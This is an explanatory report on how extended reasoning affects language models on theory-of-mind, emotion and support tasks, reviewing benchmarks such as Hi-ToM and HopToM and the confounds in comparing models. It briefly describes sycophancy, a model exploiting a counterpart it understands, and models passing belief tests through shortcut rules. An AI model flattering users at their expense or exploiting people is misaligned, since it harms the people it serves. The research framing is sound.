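# Does extended reasoning help or hurt AI on interpersonal and emotional tasks?

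## What extended reasoning is and how its social effects are measured

Extended reasoning means that a language model writes intermediate steps before it gives its answer. A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, and earlier chatbots generally began their answer with the first word they wrote. Since OpenAI released its o1 models in late 2024, the leading developers have trained their models to write out long reasoning first, usually hidden from the user, in which they try different approaches and go back over mistakes. This raised scores in mathematics and programming. But people also bring chatbots their quarrels and their grief, and the habits that help a model solve equations may not help it respond to a family rift. This is hard to test, partly because "more reasoning" can mean several different changes to a model, and partly because "social ability"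 covers tasks that have little in common.

### From direct answers to reasoning models

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I missed my sister's wedding because I had the flu. I asked Mum to tell her. That was six weeks ago and she hasn't answered a single text."

The model breaks the message into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) describes the computation each repetition requires. The model uses each of its weights (numbers fixed by training) once, and every layer also uses all the earlier tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the weights alone require about 1.7 billion multiplications per token, whether the question is easy or hard. If the model must begin its reply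 with "yes" or "no", it runs only one repetition between the end of the question and the answer.

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It gives the model more computation, since each token takes another run through the weights, and it changes the text on which the answer depends. A model that answers directly draws its answer from *P*(answer | message). With a chain of thought, it first draws a chain from *P*(chain | message) and then an answer from *P*(answer | message, chain). The chain can therefore improve the answer or make it worse. If it contains the line "the sister may never have heard about the flu", the model is much more likely to take this into account in its reply, but if it contains "the sister is punishing the user", that guess becomes a premise for everything after it.

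Researchers can measure how much an answer depends on the reasoning chain. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) uses a measure called *causal importance of reasoning*, which cuts the chain shorter and shorter and records how the model's probabilities for its answer change. If they hardly change, the chain had little effect on the answer. On emotional topics, a chain full of remarks about the user's feelings may have had no effect on the reply, even though it looks like evidence that the reply is caring.

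Chains of thought first came from prompting. Researchers showed models a few worked examples with the steps written out, and the models then wrote their own steps and did better at mathematics and logic (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*). Later work found that the phrase "let's think step by step" could replace the examples.

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's output. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the method to three ideas: generate several attempts, evaluate them with an outside signal, and raise the probability of the reasoning that succeeded. In a typical set-up, described in *The Thinking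 Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model answers each mathematics problem five times and a rule-based checker compares each final answer with the reference. If two of the five are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.4, so the right attempts are 0.6 above it and the wrong ones 0.4 below. Training then makes every token of the right attempts somewhat more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to a scaled version of those gaps.

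Under this scheme, backtracking, checking a sum twice and writing "wait" all become more common if they appear more often in successful attempts, even though nobody grades the reasoning itself.

The scheme needs a checker, though. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists answer matching, code execution and a format check. No such program can certify that a message to an estranged sister was the right one. A developer can instead use a learned judge, a second model trained to score replies, but then the reward is only as good as the judge. *SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on objective answers a bottleneck wherever the truth is ambiguous, and most of what the user above needs from a reply is ambiguous in this way.

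### Reasoning as a setting

Many developers now let people choose how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's reasoning effort setting has up to seven values, from "none" to "max", and its models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers, lists five levels, and ordinary users of Claude can choose the same levels from a menu. Some models also have a thinking mode, a setting that turns the chain of thought on or off without changing the weights, but the strongest models are losing the option to turn it off. Thinking is always on in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept the value "none".

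An effort level only loosely controls how much a model reasons. Anthropic describes it as a behavioural signal, not a strict token budget. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, no level guarantees that Claude will reason on a given request, and the reasoning per request tends to decrease as a conversation grows longer. Google's *Gemini thinking* warns that the "minimal" level does not guarantee that thinking is off. The message about the wedding contains nothing that looks like a hard problem, so a model may answer it with little or no reasoning even at a high setting, and reasoning also tends to decrease over a long personal conversation. An experimenter who wants to know how much reasoning took place has to count the reasoning tokens, which both OpenAI and Anthropic report with each response.

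The developers' advice gives some idea of what they built the setting for. In *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, a help page for the general public, Anthropic recommends more effort or thinking for mathematics, competition-level coding, project planning, document analysis and multi-step technical problems. Nothing on the list is about dealing with people. For chat on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic suggests starting at medium or low.

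### One message, five tasks

The message about the wedding can set a model at least five different tasks.

The first is to infer a belief, in this case what the sister thinks happened. She knows that the user was absent, but she knows about the flu only if the mother told her, which is unclear from the message. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to infer what others believe, want, intend or feel. A question's order of belief is the number of nested minds it involves. "The sister thinks the absence was deliberate" is first order, and "The user thinks the sister thinks it was deliberate" is second order. Researchers mostly test this ability with short stories in which a character holds a false belief, so that the right answer follows from the story.

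Naming an emotion is different because the user has not named one. Guilt and worry are both fair guesses, and the user may also feel some resentment at being ignored after a genuine illness, or at the mother. The answer key is normally whatever human labellers chose, and they can reasonably disagree.

A supportive reply has no single correct answer to check it against. It has to be something the particular user would be glad to receive. Experimenters score it using human raters, a model acting as judge, or a simulated user, which is a language model that plays the person and reports how that person feels after each reply.

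Advice goes further because it recommends an action. The chatbot might suggest that the user call the mother and ask what she said, write a proper letter, or leave the sister alone for a while. The results appear only weeks later and depend partly on someone who never spoke to the chatbot. A reply can therefore be supportive but still be bad advice. Telling the user that the sister is being childish, for example, may feel good to read but prolong the silence. That would be sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

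In all four of these tasks, the model is a bystander. It becomes a participant if, for example, the user has it negotiate with the sister's AI assistant over when to meet and who pays for the unused hotel room. It is also a participant if the user has confided in the same companion chatbot for a year and now accuses it of taking the sister's side. In these cases, each move changes what the other side does next. The relevant measures are payoffs, broken agreements and whether cooperation lasts. A model that understands the other side perfectly might use that knowledge to exploit them.

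A good result on one of these tasks is weak evidence that a model will do well on another. A model could correctly track what every character in a story believes and still give cold, impersonal replies.

That last failure involves a distinction found throughout work on support, between cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels and why, and expressed warmth, which is wording that conveys care and closeness whether or not the person has been understood. "I'm so sorry, that sounds incredibly painful, and I'm here for you" is warm, but it would suit a user whose cat had died equally well. "Six weeks is a long time to wait when you don't even know whether she heard you were ill" shows that the model has identified what is troubling the user, without using affectionate language. A chain of thought could plausibly improve the model's understanding while making its wording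 less warm, or do the reverse. An experiment that combines both in one "empathy" score could then show no change because the two effects cancel out.

### Ways of comparing more reasoning with less

Experimenters can vary reasoning in several ways, but the problem with each is that other things vary too. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses most of these methods in a single study of theory of mind, so it is a convenient guide to them.

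The oldest design is to prompt one model with and without a request for a chain of thought. The weights stay the same, so any difference in scores comes from the prompt and the reasoning it elicits. The results don't show how a trained reasoning model would behave, since a prompted chain of thought is usually much shorter. Even without the request, a modern chatbot may explain its way to an answer, though an instruction to be brief can suppress this. For some of their tests, de Haan and colleagues told every model to answer accurately "without using many words", which leaves a model with no separate thinking stage little room to reason in its answer.

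Many studies compare two separately trained models, such as DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons. This comparison can help a customer choose between the two, but it cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in many other ways. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes four stages of training: examples written in a conversational, human-like thinking style; reinforcement learning; training on both reasoning and non-reasoning data, partly to improve the model's writing; and more reinforcement learning, aimed partly at helpfulness and harmlessness. Any of these could change how the model talks to someone in distress, with or without a chain of thought. Comparing two models from the same project and with the same name does not help much either. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the Instruct and Thinking versions went through 500 and 100 steps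 of reinforcement learning respectively, with different length limits, and the Thinking version had its own mix of training data.

A little algebra shows what gets lost. Call the ordinary model N and the reasoning model R. Then

score(R, thinking on) − score(N) = [score(R, thinking on) − score(R, thinking off)] + [score(R, thinking off) − score(N)].

The first bracket is the effect of R's reasoning before it answers. The second is the effect of everything else in R's training. Suppose N scores 70 and R scores 66 with thinking on, a loss of 4 points. If R scores 60 with thinking off, the reasoning raised the score by 6 points and the rest of the training lowered it by 10. If R scores 72 with thinking off, the reasoning lowered the score by 6 points and the rest of the training raised it by 2. The scores of 70 and 66 alone can't distinguish these cases, which need opposite remedies.

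Comparing a model's results with thinking mode on and off measures the effect of thinking while the weights stay the same. Zhu and colleagues explain that the two modes of the Qwen3 models differ only in a few tokens of the template around the user's message. To turn thinking off, the template inserts an empty thinking block, and the model continues as if the thinking were already finished. Published names can make the two modes look like different models. For example, "Qwen3-8B" and "Qwen3-8B-Reasoning" in the study by Gong and colleagues are one set of weights in two modes.

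Comparing one model with thinking on and off is still imperfect. Because the two modes share weights, training one can change the other. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with thinking off, the visible answers grew longer and filled up with "wait" and "alternatively", as in thinking mode. They call this thinking leakage, and it probably happened because the more reflective attempts earned more reward. Google's *Thinking* likewise notes that some Gemini 2.5 models may still put reasoning-style text in the reply when their thinking budget is zero. Careful researchers therefore check that replies with thinking off contain no such text. The comparison also requires a model whose thinking can be switched off. Claude was the only model for which de Haan and colleagues could do this entirely, and they advise reading their comparisons as behavioural because they could not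 control them perfectly. For the newest commercial models that have no off setting, researchers have to compare levels of reasoning effort instead.

Varying the effort setting gives something like a dose-response curve, because the same model answers the same question with more or less reasoning. But the amount of reasoning at each setting is uncertain, and other things may change with it. Anthropic states that effort affects all the tokens in a response, including the visible text, although on Claude Fable 5.2 it barely changes the length of replies. If a low setting made a comforting reply shorter, raters might mark it down for its brevity, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the lower rating to reduced reasoning. Effort levels also aren't equivalent across models, or even across versions of one model.

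Hard questions tend to produce both longer chains of reasoning and more errors, so a correlation between long chains and wrong answers doesn't show that the length itself does harm. To test that, an experimenter has to change the length directly. Gong and colleagues did this with open models by setting a maximum length for the thinking. When a chain passed the limit, they inserted the marker that closes the thinking block, which forced the model to answer from the reasoning it had so far. This shows whether the later reasoning improves the answer. However, a chain cut off in the middle may differ from the shorter chain a model would have written if it had been trained to be brief.

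A cap on thinking limits only the reasoning, while an ordinary output limit covers both the reasoning and the answer. OpenAI warns that a response can run out of tokens before any visible text appears, and it recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they first experiment. Gong and colleagues set a general output limit of 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. With a limit that low, some long chains of reasoning may be counted as reasoning failures when the model ran out of tokens before answering.

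The remaining design compares models trained with and without reasoning. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) studies open-vocabulary emotion recognition, where the model may use any emotion words. One version of the model learned to write a thinking passage before the emotion words. The other learned to write only the emotion words, and its reinforcement learning directly rewarded their accuracy. This design comes closest to the developer's decision about whether to teach reasoning for this task at all. But the reasoning version has to learn from example reasoning chains, and those in its training data were rather coarse. If it does worse, the cause may be reasoning about emotions or the examples it learned from.

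## Working out what other people believe

Psychologists test whether someone can distinguish another person's beliefs from the facts by telling a story in which a character is mistaken. In the classic story, as retold by Lu, Zhang and colleagues in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The test question is where Sally will look when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because she did not see Anne move the marble. Anyone who answers "the box" has given the marble's real location instead of Sally's belief about it.

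Here is a slightly harder example. Priya puts the keys in a drawer while Tom watches, then goes out. Tom moves the keys to a bowl. Priya sees him do it through the window, but Tom doesn't notice her. Where does Tom think Priya will look for the keys?

The answer is the drawer, although Priya knows they are in the bowl. The question is second-order because it is about what Tom thinks Priya believes. Test designers can add as many people as they like. Hi-ToM, a widely used set of computer-generated stories, has questions up to the fourth order, such as "Where does Oliver think Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is?"

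Working out what other people believe is closer to mathematics than any other task about people. The story determines the answer, and a model can work towards it by listing who was present at each event. If extended reasoning helps with any task about people, it should help with this one. It mostly does, but many of the test questions are easier than they look, and reasoning models tend to make a particular mistake of their own.

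### Claude with thinking on and off

De Haan and colleagues directly compared Claude with and without thinking, and also tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Grok-3-mini. They took most of their tests from a battery that researchers had used in 2023 to compare language models with children aged seven to ten. It includes first- and second-order Sally–Anne stories. In the Strange Stories, the model has to explain why a character said something untrue, which may be a lie, a joke, sarcasm or a double bluff. In the Imposing Memory test, the model answers true-or-false questions about longer stories, some about nested mental states and some about plain facts. A model earned two points for a right answer with sound reasoning, one for a near miss or for switching between a wrong and a right answer when asked why, and none for wrong reasoning.

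Claude got full marks on the Sally–Anne stories both with and without thinking, and thinking made almost no difference on the Strange Stories. On the Imposing Memory test, Claude scored 100% with thinking and 92% without.

The gap was wider on a set of altered stories. In 2023, the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3 could pass standard false-belief tests but fail when a detail changed, such as a container becoming transparent. Ullman's stories may be in newer models' training data, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles. On the 14 questions they scored, Claude averaged about 71% with thinking and 50% without.

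Practically every model failed four of those questions. On the other ten, Claude with thinking got full marks. Without thinking, it got full marks on four and half marks on six. In one of these stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, writes a label and then reads "nike shoes" on it. Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When asked why, it corrected itself, noting that Jake had packed the box and written the label himself. The follow-up question gave the model room for a chain of thought, but only after it had already answered.

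De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more robust, meaning that they more reliably find answers they could already reach. They do not think it adds a new kind of social ability. The half marks fit the robustness claim well but are weaker evidence that no new ability has appeared. Showing that would require asking a base model each question many times and checking whether at least one attempt succeeds, which is the experiment De Haan and colleagues recommend for future work. Claude with thinking off can't replace the base model in this test because it has the same training as Claude with thinking on.

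The samples are also small. The 14 altered questions come from seven stories with two questions each, and a model that misreads a story will often get both wrong. Scores within the Imposing Memory test move in steps of an eighth or a quarter, which implies that each is based on only a handful of questions. The instruction to answer in few words can't have caused the gaps, though, because the researchers used it only for the Sally–Anne and Strange Stories tests, where thinking made little difference.

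Every model scored zero on a story in which Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase and leaves, and then Adu comes home and enters the room. The expected answer is that Adu will look on the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view. In its reasoning summary, Claude classified the story as a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look where he had left the flower. In a companion story, the flower moves from a transparent bag to an aquarium, and only GPT-5 received half marks.

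De Haan and colleagues suspect that a reader has to picture the room to understand the flower stories. But Claude solved another story, about a see-through box, in which the text states that "you can see what is inside". In the flower stories, the reader has to work that out. The flower stories also mention that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, which nudges a reader towards the standard answer.

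Larger tests without reasoning found the same weakness. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) had 22 models directly answer questions from 46 kinds of task. Most scores on emotion and desire were between 80% and 95%, but the median score on questions about what another person can perceive was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four options.

### How many minds a question really involves

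Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan are in the kitchen, and they all see one another watching as Ben moves a cake from the table to the fridge. A model asked where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is could ignore three of the four people and still correctly answer that it's in the fridge.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that takes this into account, called effective order. Take a question that names *k* people and read it one person at a time: what Amy thinks, then what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on up to the full chain. For the chain of the first *j* people, let *s*ⱼ be the latest event in the story that settles the answer. The effective order is the number of different events in the list:

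*r* = |{*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ}|

In the kitchen example, the move to the fridge settles all four chains. So *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and *s*₄ are the same event, and this fourth-order question has an effective order of 1.

In this version, people leave one at a time. All four see the cake on the table, and Dan goes home. The other three see it go into the fridge, and Carol goes home. Amy and Ben see it go into the oven, and Ben goes home. Amy, alone, puts it in the cupboard. Amy thinks the cake is in the cupboard. She thinks Ben thinks it is in the oven, that Ben thinks Carol thinks it is in the fridge, and that Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is on the table. Each of these four chains depends on a different event, so the same question now has an effective order of 4.

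Even in this version, a model that skipped to the last name would be right, because Dan really does think the cake is on the table. Full effective order shows that the layers rest on different events, but it doesn't guarantee that a model needed them all to answer. The researchers therefore count such coincidences separately.

They applied the measure to three older benchmarks, using the action logs from which the stories were generated. Only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions (2.5%) needed a separate event for each layer, and the average effective order was 2.07. In 85% of the fourth-order questions, the right answer was also the answer to a shorter chain or the object's real location. ToMi and ExploreToM stop at second order, and even at that level only 36.2% of ToMi's questions and 6.6% of ExploreToM's had full effective order. Questions usually fell short because an added person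 had seen the same event as someone else, or because people had left at different times but nobody had moved the object in between.

A high score on Hi-ToM is therefore weak evidence of fourth-order reasoning. To measure it properly, You and colleagues built HopToM, a set of 1,000 questions that all have full effective order. They wrote ten plots with elements such as secret observers, lies and news that arrives late, made ten variants of each, and wrote every variant as both a narrative and a dialogue. The table gives average accuracy for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. HopTrace is the team's method, described below.

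| Accuracy (%) by order of belief | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| Prompted chain of thought | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Extended thinking | – | – | – | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| HopTrace | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 |
| HopTrace with extended thinking | – | – | – | 83.2 | 85.8 |

Reasoning clearly helps models work out what other people believe. On fourth-order questions, a prompted chain of thought roughly doubles accuracy and extended thinking triples it. The comparison is imperfect because the direct figures cover narratives and dialogues, while the chain-of-thought figures cover only narratives. But on the 500 narrative questions alone, a chain of thought raised average accuracy from 39.7% to 55.2%. Claude and Gemini gained about 25 points each, while GPT-6 Sol, which was already far ahead, gained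 less than three.

The effect of thinking may be larger than the table suggests. The direct runs did not request extended thinking, but Claude Opus 5.5 cannot turn it off, so it may have done some reasoning before giving its "direct" answers. This might also help explain an odd result from a multiple-choice version of the test. With seven options, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 34.0% to 92.4%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 36.2% to 30.0%. Options let a model eliminate wrong answers, but Claude may also have thought more in that format.

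People struggle with these questions too. Twenty participants each read three of the stories and answered without being able to look back. They got 58.3% of the first-order questions right and 6.7% of the fourth-order ones. The comparison with the models is unfair to people, because the models had the text in front of them. Still, the results suggest that people rarely need to track beliefs nested four deep in everyday life, and that first- and second-order scores matter most for a chatbot that talks to people about their families.

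### Recording who knows what

When models get a nested question wrong, they often give the correct answer to a shorter version of it. At fourth order, this was true of 75% of the wrong answers from the open model Gemma 4 31B and 50% of those from Qwen3-32B. To trace where these answers came from, You and colleagues hid one paragraph of the story at a time and measured how much less likely the model's original answer became. In more than 80% of these cases, hiding the paragraph that determines the answer to the shorter question had the largest effect. Hiding the paragraph that determines the answer to the full question made almost no difference.

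HopTrace prevents this by separating the recording of perspectives from the answering. A language model reads the story once and writes a record of each relevant event: where the object was, who saw it there, and who knew about whose seeing it. A short conventional program then answers the questions from those records. For the house keys, the records would amount to this:

1. The keys are in the drawer. Priya and Tom both know this, and each knows that the other does.
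2. The keys are in the bowl. Tom knows this, and Priya knows that he does, but Tom doesn't know that she saw.

To find out where Tom thinks Priya thinks the keys are, the program searches backwards from the latest record for one that covers Tom's view of what Priya knows. It rejects record 2, because Tom believes he was alone, and uses record 1, which gives the drawer as the answer. The program runs a new search for every chain, because the record that settles what Tom believes may be the wrong starting point for finding what Tom thinks Priya believes.

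Accuracy fell by 23.5 points when the team reduced the records to who was involved, leaving out who knew about whom. When language models applied the search rules in place of the program, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed accurate, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash fell to 29.2% and 34.4%. On a subset of 90 questions, correct records raised the program's score from 73.1% to 100%, so the remaining errors came from the recording. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, though, because the program applies the same rule that the team used to certify the answers. On first-order questions, HopTrace beats a plain chain of thought by only 1.5 points.

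Earlier methods pursued the same aim through prompts. SimToM has the model cut the story down to what a character saw and then answer from the shortened version. This works for Sally but is less suited to the question about Tom, which depends on what Tom thinks Priya saw. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with RecToM, a method that constructs Tom's view from the full story and then Priya's view from Tom's. The nested question then becomes a plain question about where the keys are.

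Lei and colleagues report 100% on Hi-ToM with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, but when You and colleagues ran RecToM on their four models, it averaged 72.0%. The answer key may explain part of the difference, since 138 of Hi-ToM's 600 questions have conflicting answers in its two released versions. On HopToM's narratives, RecToM did no better overall than a chain of thought (54.9% against 55.2%) and used about 39 times as many tokens per story as HopTrace. SimToM matched a chain of thought for Claude and did worse for the other three models. Current models may need such prompts less because they already do something similar. In summaries of Claude's thinking, de Haan and colleagues found it separating what each character believed without being told to.

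However, HopTrace requires definite facts. The message about the missed wedding leaves unclear what the sister was told, so nobody could write her record from it. You et al. leave such uncertain beliefs to future work.

### Thought Tracing and the habit of expecting a mistake

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, developed Thought Tracing, a method that tracks several hypotheses about a person's thoughts at once. It goes through a text step by step. At each step, a language model infers what the person perceived and writes four hypotheses about what they are thinking. When the person does something, the model rates how likely that action would be under each hypothesis, and the method gives more weight to the hypotheses that explain it best. It discards weak hypotheses along the way and summarises the rest at the end.

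Suppose the sister either never heard about the flu or knows about it and is angry anyway. She asks a cousin whether the user "even had a reason". That question might be 70% likely if she never heard and 10% likely if she knows. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she never heard is now 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or about 0.88.

On ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded version of ToMi, this method raised GPT-4o's score from 59.5% to 76.0%, compared with 67.0% for ordinary chain of thought. Removing the step in which the model works out what the person perceived lowered three models' scores by 12.8 to 19.5 points, while weighting all hypotheses equally lowered them by less than 5. As in the flower stories and HopTrace's faulty records, the difficulty lies largely in working out who saw what.

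Kim and colleagues also tested early reasoning models and found their performance uneven. In some ParaphrasedToMi stories the character has a false belief about where an object is, and in others the character knows. At high reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3-mini answered 99.5% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 28.5% of the true-belief ones. At low effort it scored 62.5% and 65.5%. Its overall score was 64.0% in both cases, so the extra reasoning only shifted errors from false-belief to true-belief questions. OpenAI's o1 also did better on false-belief questions, although more effort raised its true-belief score from 37.0% to 49.0%. Across their four benchmarks, Kim and colleagues found no consistent relation between effort and accuracy. Gong and colleagues later tested this relation directly.

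Prompting models to use a chain of thought had a milder effect in the same direction. In all four ordinary models that Kim and colleagues tested, it raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 38.5% to 76.0% on false beliefs and fell from 80.5% to 58.0% on true ones.

Errors in the answer key may explain some of the lost marks. You et al. found that their program's answers differed from the original ToMi key on 32% of the second-order questions that the benchmark marks as not requiring theory of mind. But errors on that scale would not lower a sound reasoner's score to 28.5%.

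Models make the same mistake in the flower stories. Adu can see the flower and so has a true belief, but the models reason as if he must have missed something. This is probably because well-known stories of this type nearly always depend on a false belief, so models that recognise the type assume there is one. A chatbot with this habit might tell the user that the sister can't have heard about the flu, when the message leaves that open. HopToM can't show whether newer models still do this, because its questions above first order always involve someone whom another person believes to have missed an event. Assuming that people have missed things gives a model an advantage on those questions.

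### What training on belief stories teaches

A program can check answers to questions about false-belief stories, so developers can use them for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters this way, using 3,200 questions from ExploreToM and from newly generated stories in the style of Hi-ToM. The training included no fourth-order questions, yet the smallest model's accuracy on them rose from 23.8% to 85.8%.

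Training drastically shortened the reasoning chains of models with up to 3 billion weights, which the researchers call reasoning collapse. The 1.5-billion model's responses shrank by 88.4% while its Hi-ToM score nearly doubled. Only the 7-billion models kept writing out who knew what, and their chains contained useful information. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 77.3% when it received chains from one of these models with the concluding sentence removed.

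But models could do well on these questions without learning to reason through them. Lu and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the right answers. The smallest model then reached 88.2% on the fourth-order questions and a 7-billion-parameter model reached 94.0%, about as good as the best result from reinforcement learning.

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on first-, second- and third-order Hi-ToM questions. Before training, the model answered 65.8% of first-order questions correctly, but only about 30% of third- and fourth-order ones. After training, it scored 73.3% on first-order questions, 77.5% on second-order, 86.7% on third-order and 94.2% on fourth-order, which it had not seen in training. A model that had learned to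 follow beliefs should not be better at tracking four nested beliefs than one. When Sarangi and Salam trained only on fourth-order questions, first-order accuracy fell to 35.0%.

Little of the skill carried over to other tests. On OpenToM, a benchmark that Sarangi and Salam kept out of training, their seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model using a chain of thought. Training on FANToM, a set of conversations that people join and leave, raised accuracy on its yes-or-no questions to over 90%, but it did not improve the model's ability to list which characters knew a fact in conversations of the same kind.

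Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, showed what such models could have learned instead. They had a language model propose simple rules that might give the right answer without considering beliefs, and tested each rule on new questions. A single rule answered 95% of Hi-ToM questions correctly, and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones. The rule was to give the object's location at the moment when the outermost character in the question leaves the scene. Four of the eight datasets they checked had shortcuts, including every one the other two teams had trained on.

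They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on OpenToM, which had passed the check. Reinforcement learning with a chain of thought reached 89.1%, supervised fine-tuning 83.1%, and reinforcement learning without a chain of thought 78.7%. Both reinforcement learning models started from the same weights and used the same stories, so the 10-point difference is good evidence that the reasoning itself helped. On conversations from another clean dataset, ToMATO, the difference was 3 points. On ExploreToM, which has shortcuts, the ranking of the three methods reversed and all of them scored above 94%. That explains why Lu and colleagues saw no advantage in reasoning.

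The model trained to reason also generalized better than the one given supervised fine-tuning. Zhong and colleagues reversed the correct answers by making minimal edits to the stories, such as replacing "like" with "dislike". Accuracy on OpenToM fell by 7.9 points for the reasoning model and by 17.1 for the supervised one. When trained only on first-order questions, the reasoning model scored 74.3% on second-order questions and the supervised model scored 65.3%. The supervised model did better in only one category of ToMATO questions, emotion, where it led by 1.2 points.

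Even with clean data, the skill did not transfer very well to other tests. After training on OpenToM, the reasoning model improved from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO. It gained more on ExploreToM, from 62.0% to 71.0%, but models can also score well on that test by taking shortcuts. All three studies used small models from a single family, so their results may not apply to the largest models.

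## When longer thinking makes answers about people worse

Overthinking means reasoning past the point where it helps, which wastes computation or turns a right answer wrong. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that studies consistently find that accuracy rises with reasoning length, peaks and then declines, and that wrong answers often have longer reasoning chains than right ones. Gong and colleagues argue that long reasoning, which helps in mathematics, hurts performance on questions about other people's minds. Their study is the most direct evidence for that view, but much of the harm they report may come from an output limit that stopped models before they could answer.

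### Nine models on three tests

Gong and colleagues chose three multiple-choice tests. Hi-ToM's stories include characters who lie. ToMATO's questions are about conversations between role-playing models, and cover one speaker's state of mind or what that speaker thinks is in the other's mind. ToMBench has mostly first-order questions about short everyday stories. The table pairs each model that answers directly with a reasoning counterpart, but only the two Qwen3 rows compare the same weights with thinking off and on.

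| Accuracy (%), direct → reasoning | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

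Scores were higher with reasoning in every comparison on ToMBench and lower in every comparison on ToMATO. On Hi-ToM, they were higher in two comparisons and lower in three, with one Qwen3 model scoring higher with reasoning and the other scoring lower.

The ToMBench gains were largest on questions about beliefs, where thinking raised Qwen3-8B from 65.6% to 83.3% and DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 9 points. On questions about what a character wants, R1 did slightly worse than V3, and Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with thinking than without it. On ToMATO, the losses were concentrated in the second-order questions. Qwen3-8B scored about 72% on first-order beliefs with or without thinking, but thinking lowered its second-order score from 59.5% to 49.3%.

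The largest gap is on Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, the highest level, where R1 scored 19.6% and V3 scored 60.8%. On first-order questions, R1 was ahead, with 76.2% against 65.0%. V3's fourth-order score is odd because it is slightly higher than its 60.0% on second-order questions. Few of the fourth-order questions need four separate perspectives (You et al.), so a quick answer can be right without following the whole chain of beliefs.

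### Answers that may have run out of room

To explain these losses, Gong and colleagues looked at response length. On Hi-ToM, many of R1's wrong answers ran to around 8,000 to 10,000 characters, while its right answers were much shorter. The long wrong answers came mainly from the higher-order questions. The pattern was weaker on ToMATO and weaker still on ToMBench. The researchers call this reasoning collapse, meaning that the longer the model thinks, the more likely it is to fail.

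However, the limit of 2,048 tokens per response could produce the same pattern by cutting off long responses. English text averages roughly four to five characters per token, so a response that hits the limit is about 8,000 to 10,000 characters long. R1's errors are concentrated at that length.

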